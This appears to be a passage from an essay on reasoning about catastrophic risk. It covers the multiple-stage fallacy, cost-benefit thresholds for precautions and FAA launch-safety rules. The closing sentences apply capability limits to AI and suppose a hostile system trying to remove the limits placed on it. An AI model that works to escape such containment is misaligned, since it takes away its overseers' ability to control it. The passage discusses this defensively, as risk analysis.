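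Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can make almost any outcome look unlikely. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. At 50% each, his chance of passing them all was about 2%, but he won. One weakness of the calculation was that a candidate who survives the early stages has shown unexpected strength, so the later ones should be easier. With chances of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 90%, the total would be about 14%. Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. Forecasters can also underestimate the total by overlooking other possible routes to the same outcome.

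Some decisions do not require an exact probability. Suppose a precaution would halve the risk of disaster. By a simple comparison of costs and benefits, it is worth taking if half the risk multiplied by the loss is greater than the precaution's cost. If it costs a thousandth as much as the disaster, it is worth taking at any risk above 0.2%. Every figure in the table of invented estimates is far above that, so people who disagreed about the weights could still agree to act. If the precaution cost a tenth as much, the threshold would be 20%, and they would have to settle their disagreement first.

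Launch safety analysts can also be cautious by using whichever end of a range implies more danger to people. In an example from the FAA, a rocket is equally likely to fail in its first or second stage, but the data are so thin that the first stage's share of failures could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The analyst should assume 60% at Vandenberg in California, where a first-stage failure would endanger more people, and 40% at Cape Canaveral in Florida, where a second-stage failure would be worse.

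For accidents that could injure many people, the launch rules also offer a method that does not use the rocket's chance of failure. The company can show that any reasonably foreseeable failure, if it happened, would cause no more than 0.001 expected casualties in areas the company does not control (eCFR). For this requirement, it then doesn't matter whether the rocket belongs with the 17% group or the 71% group. An AI developer could try something similar by limiting what a system can reach, so that even a hostile one could do little damage. Unlike a launch company, the developer would need the limit to hold against the system's own attempts to remove it.
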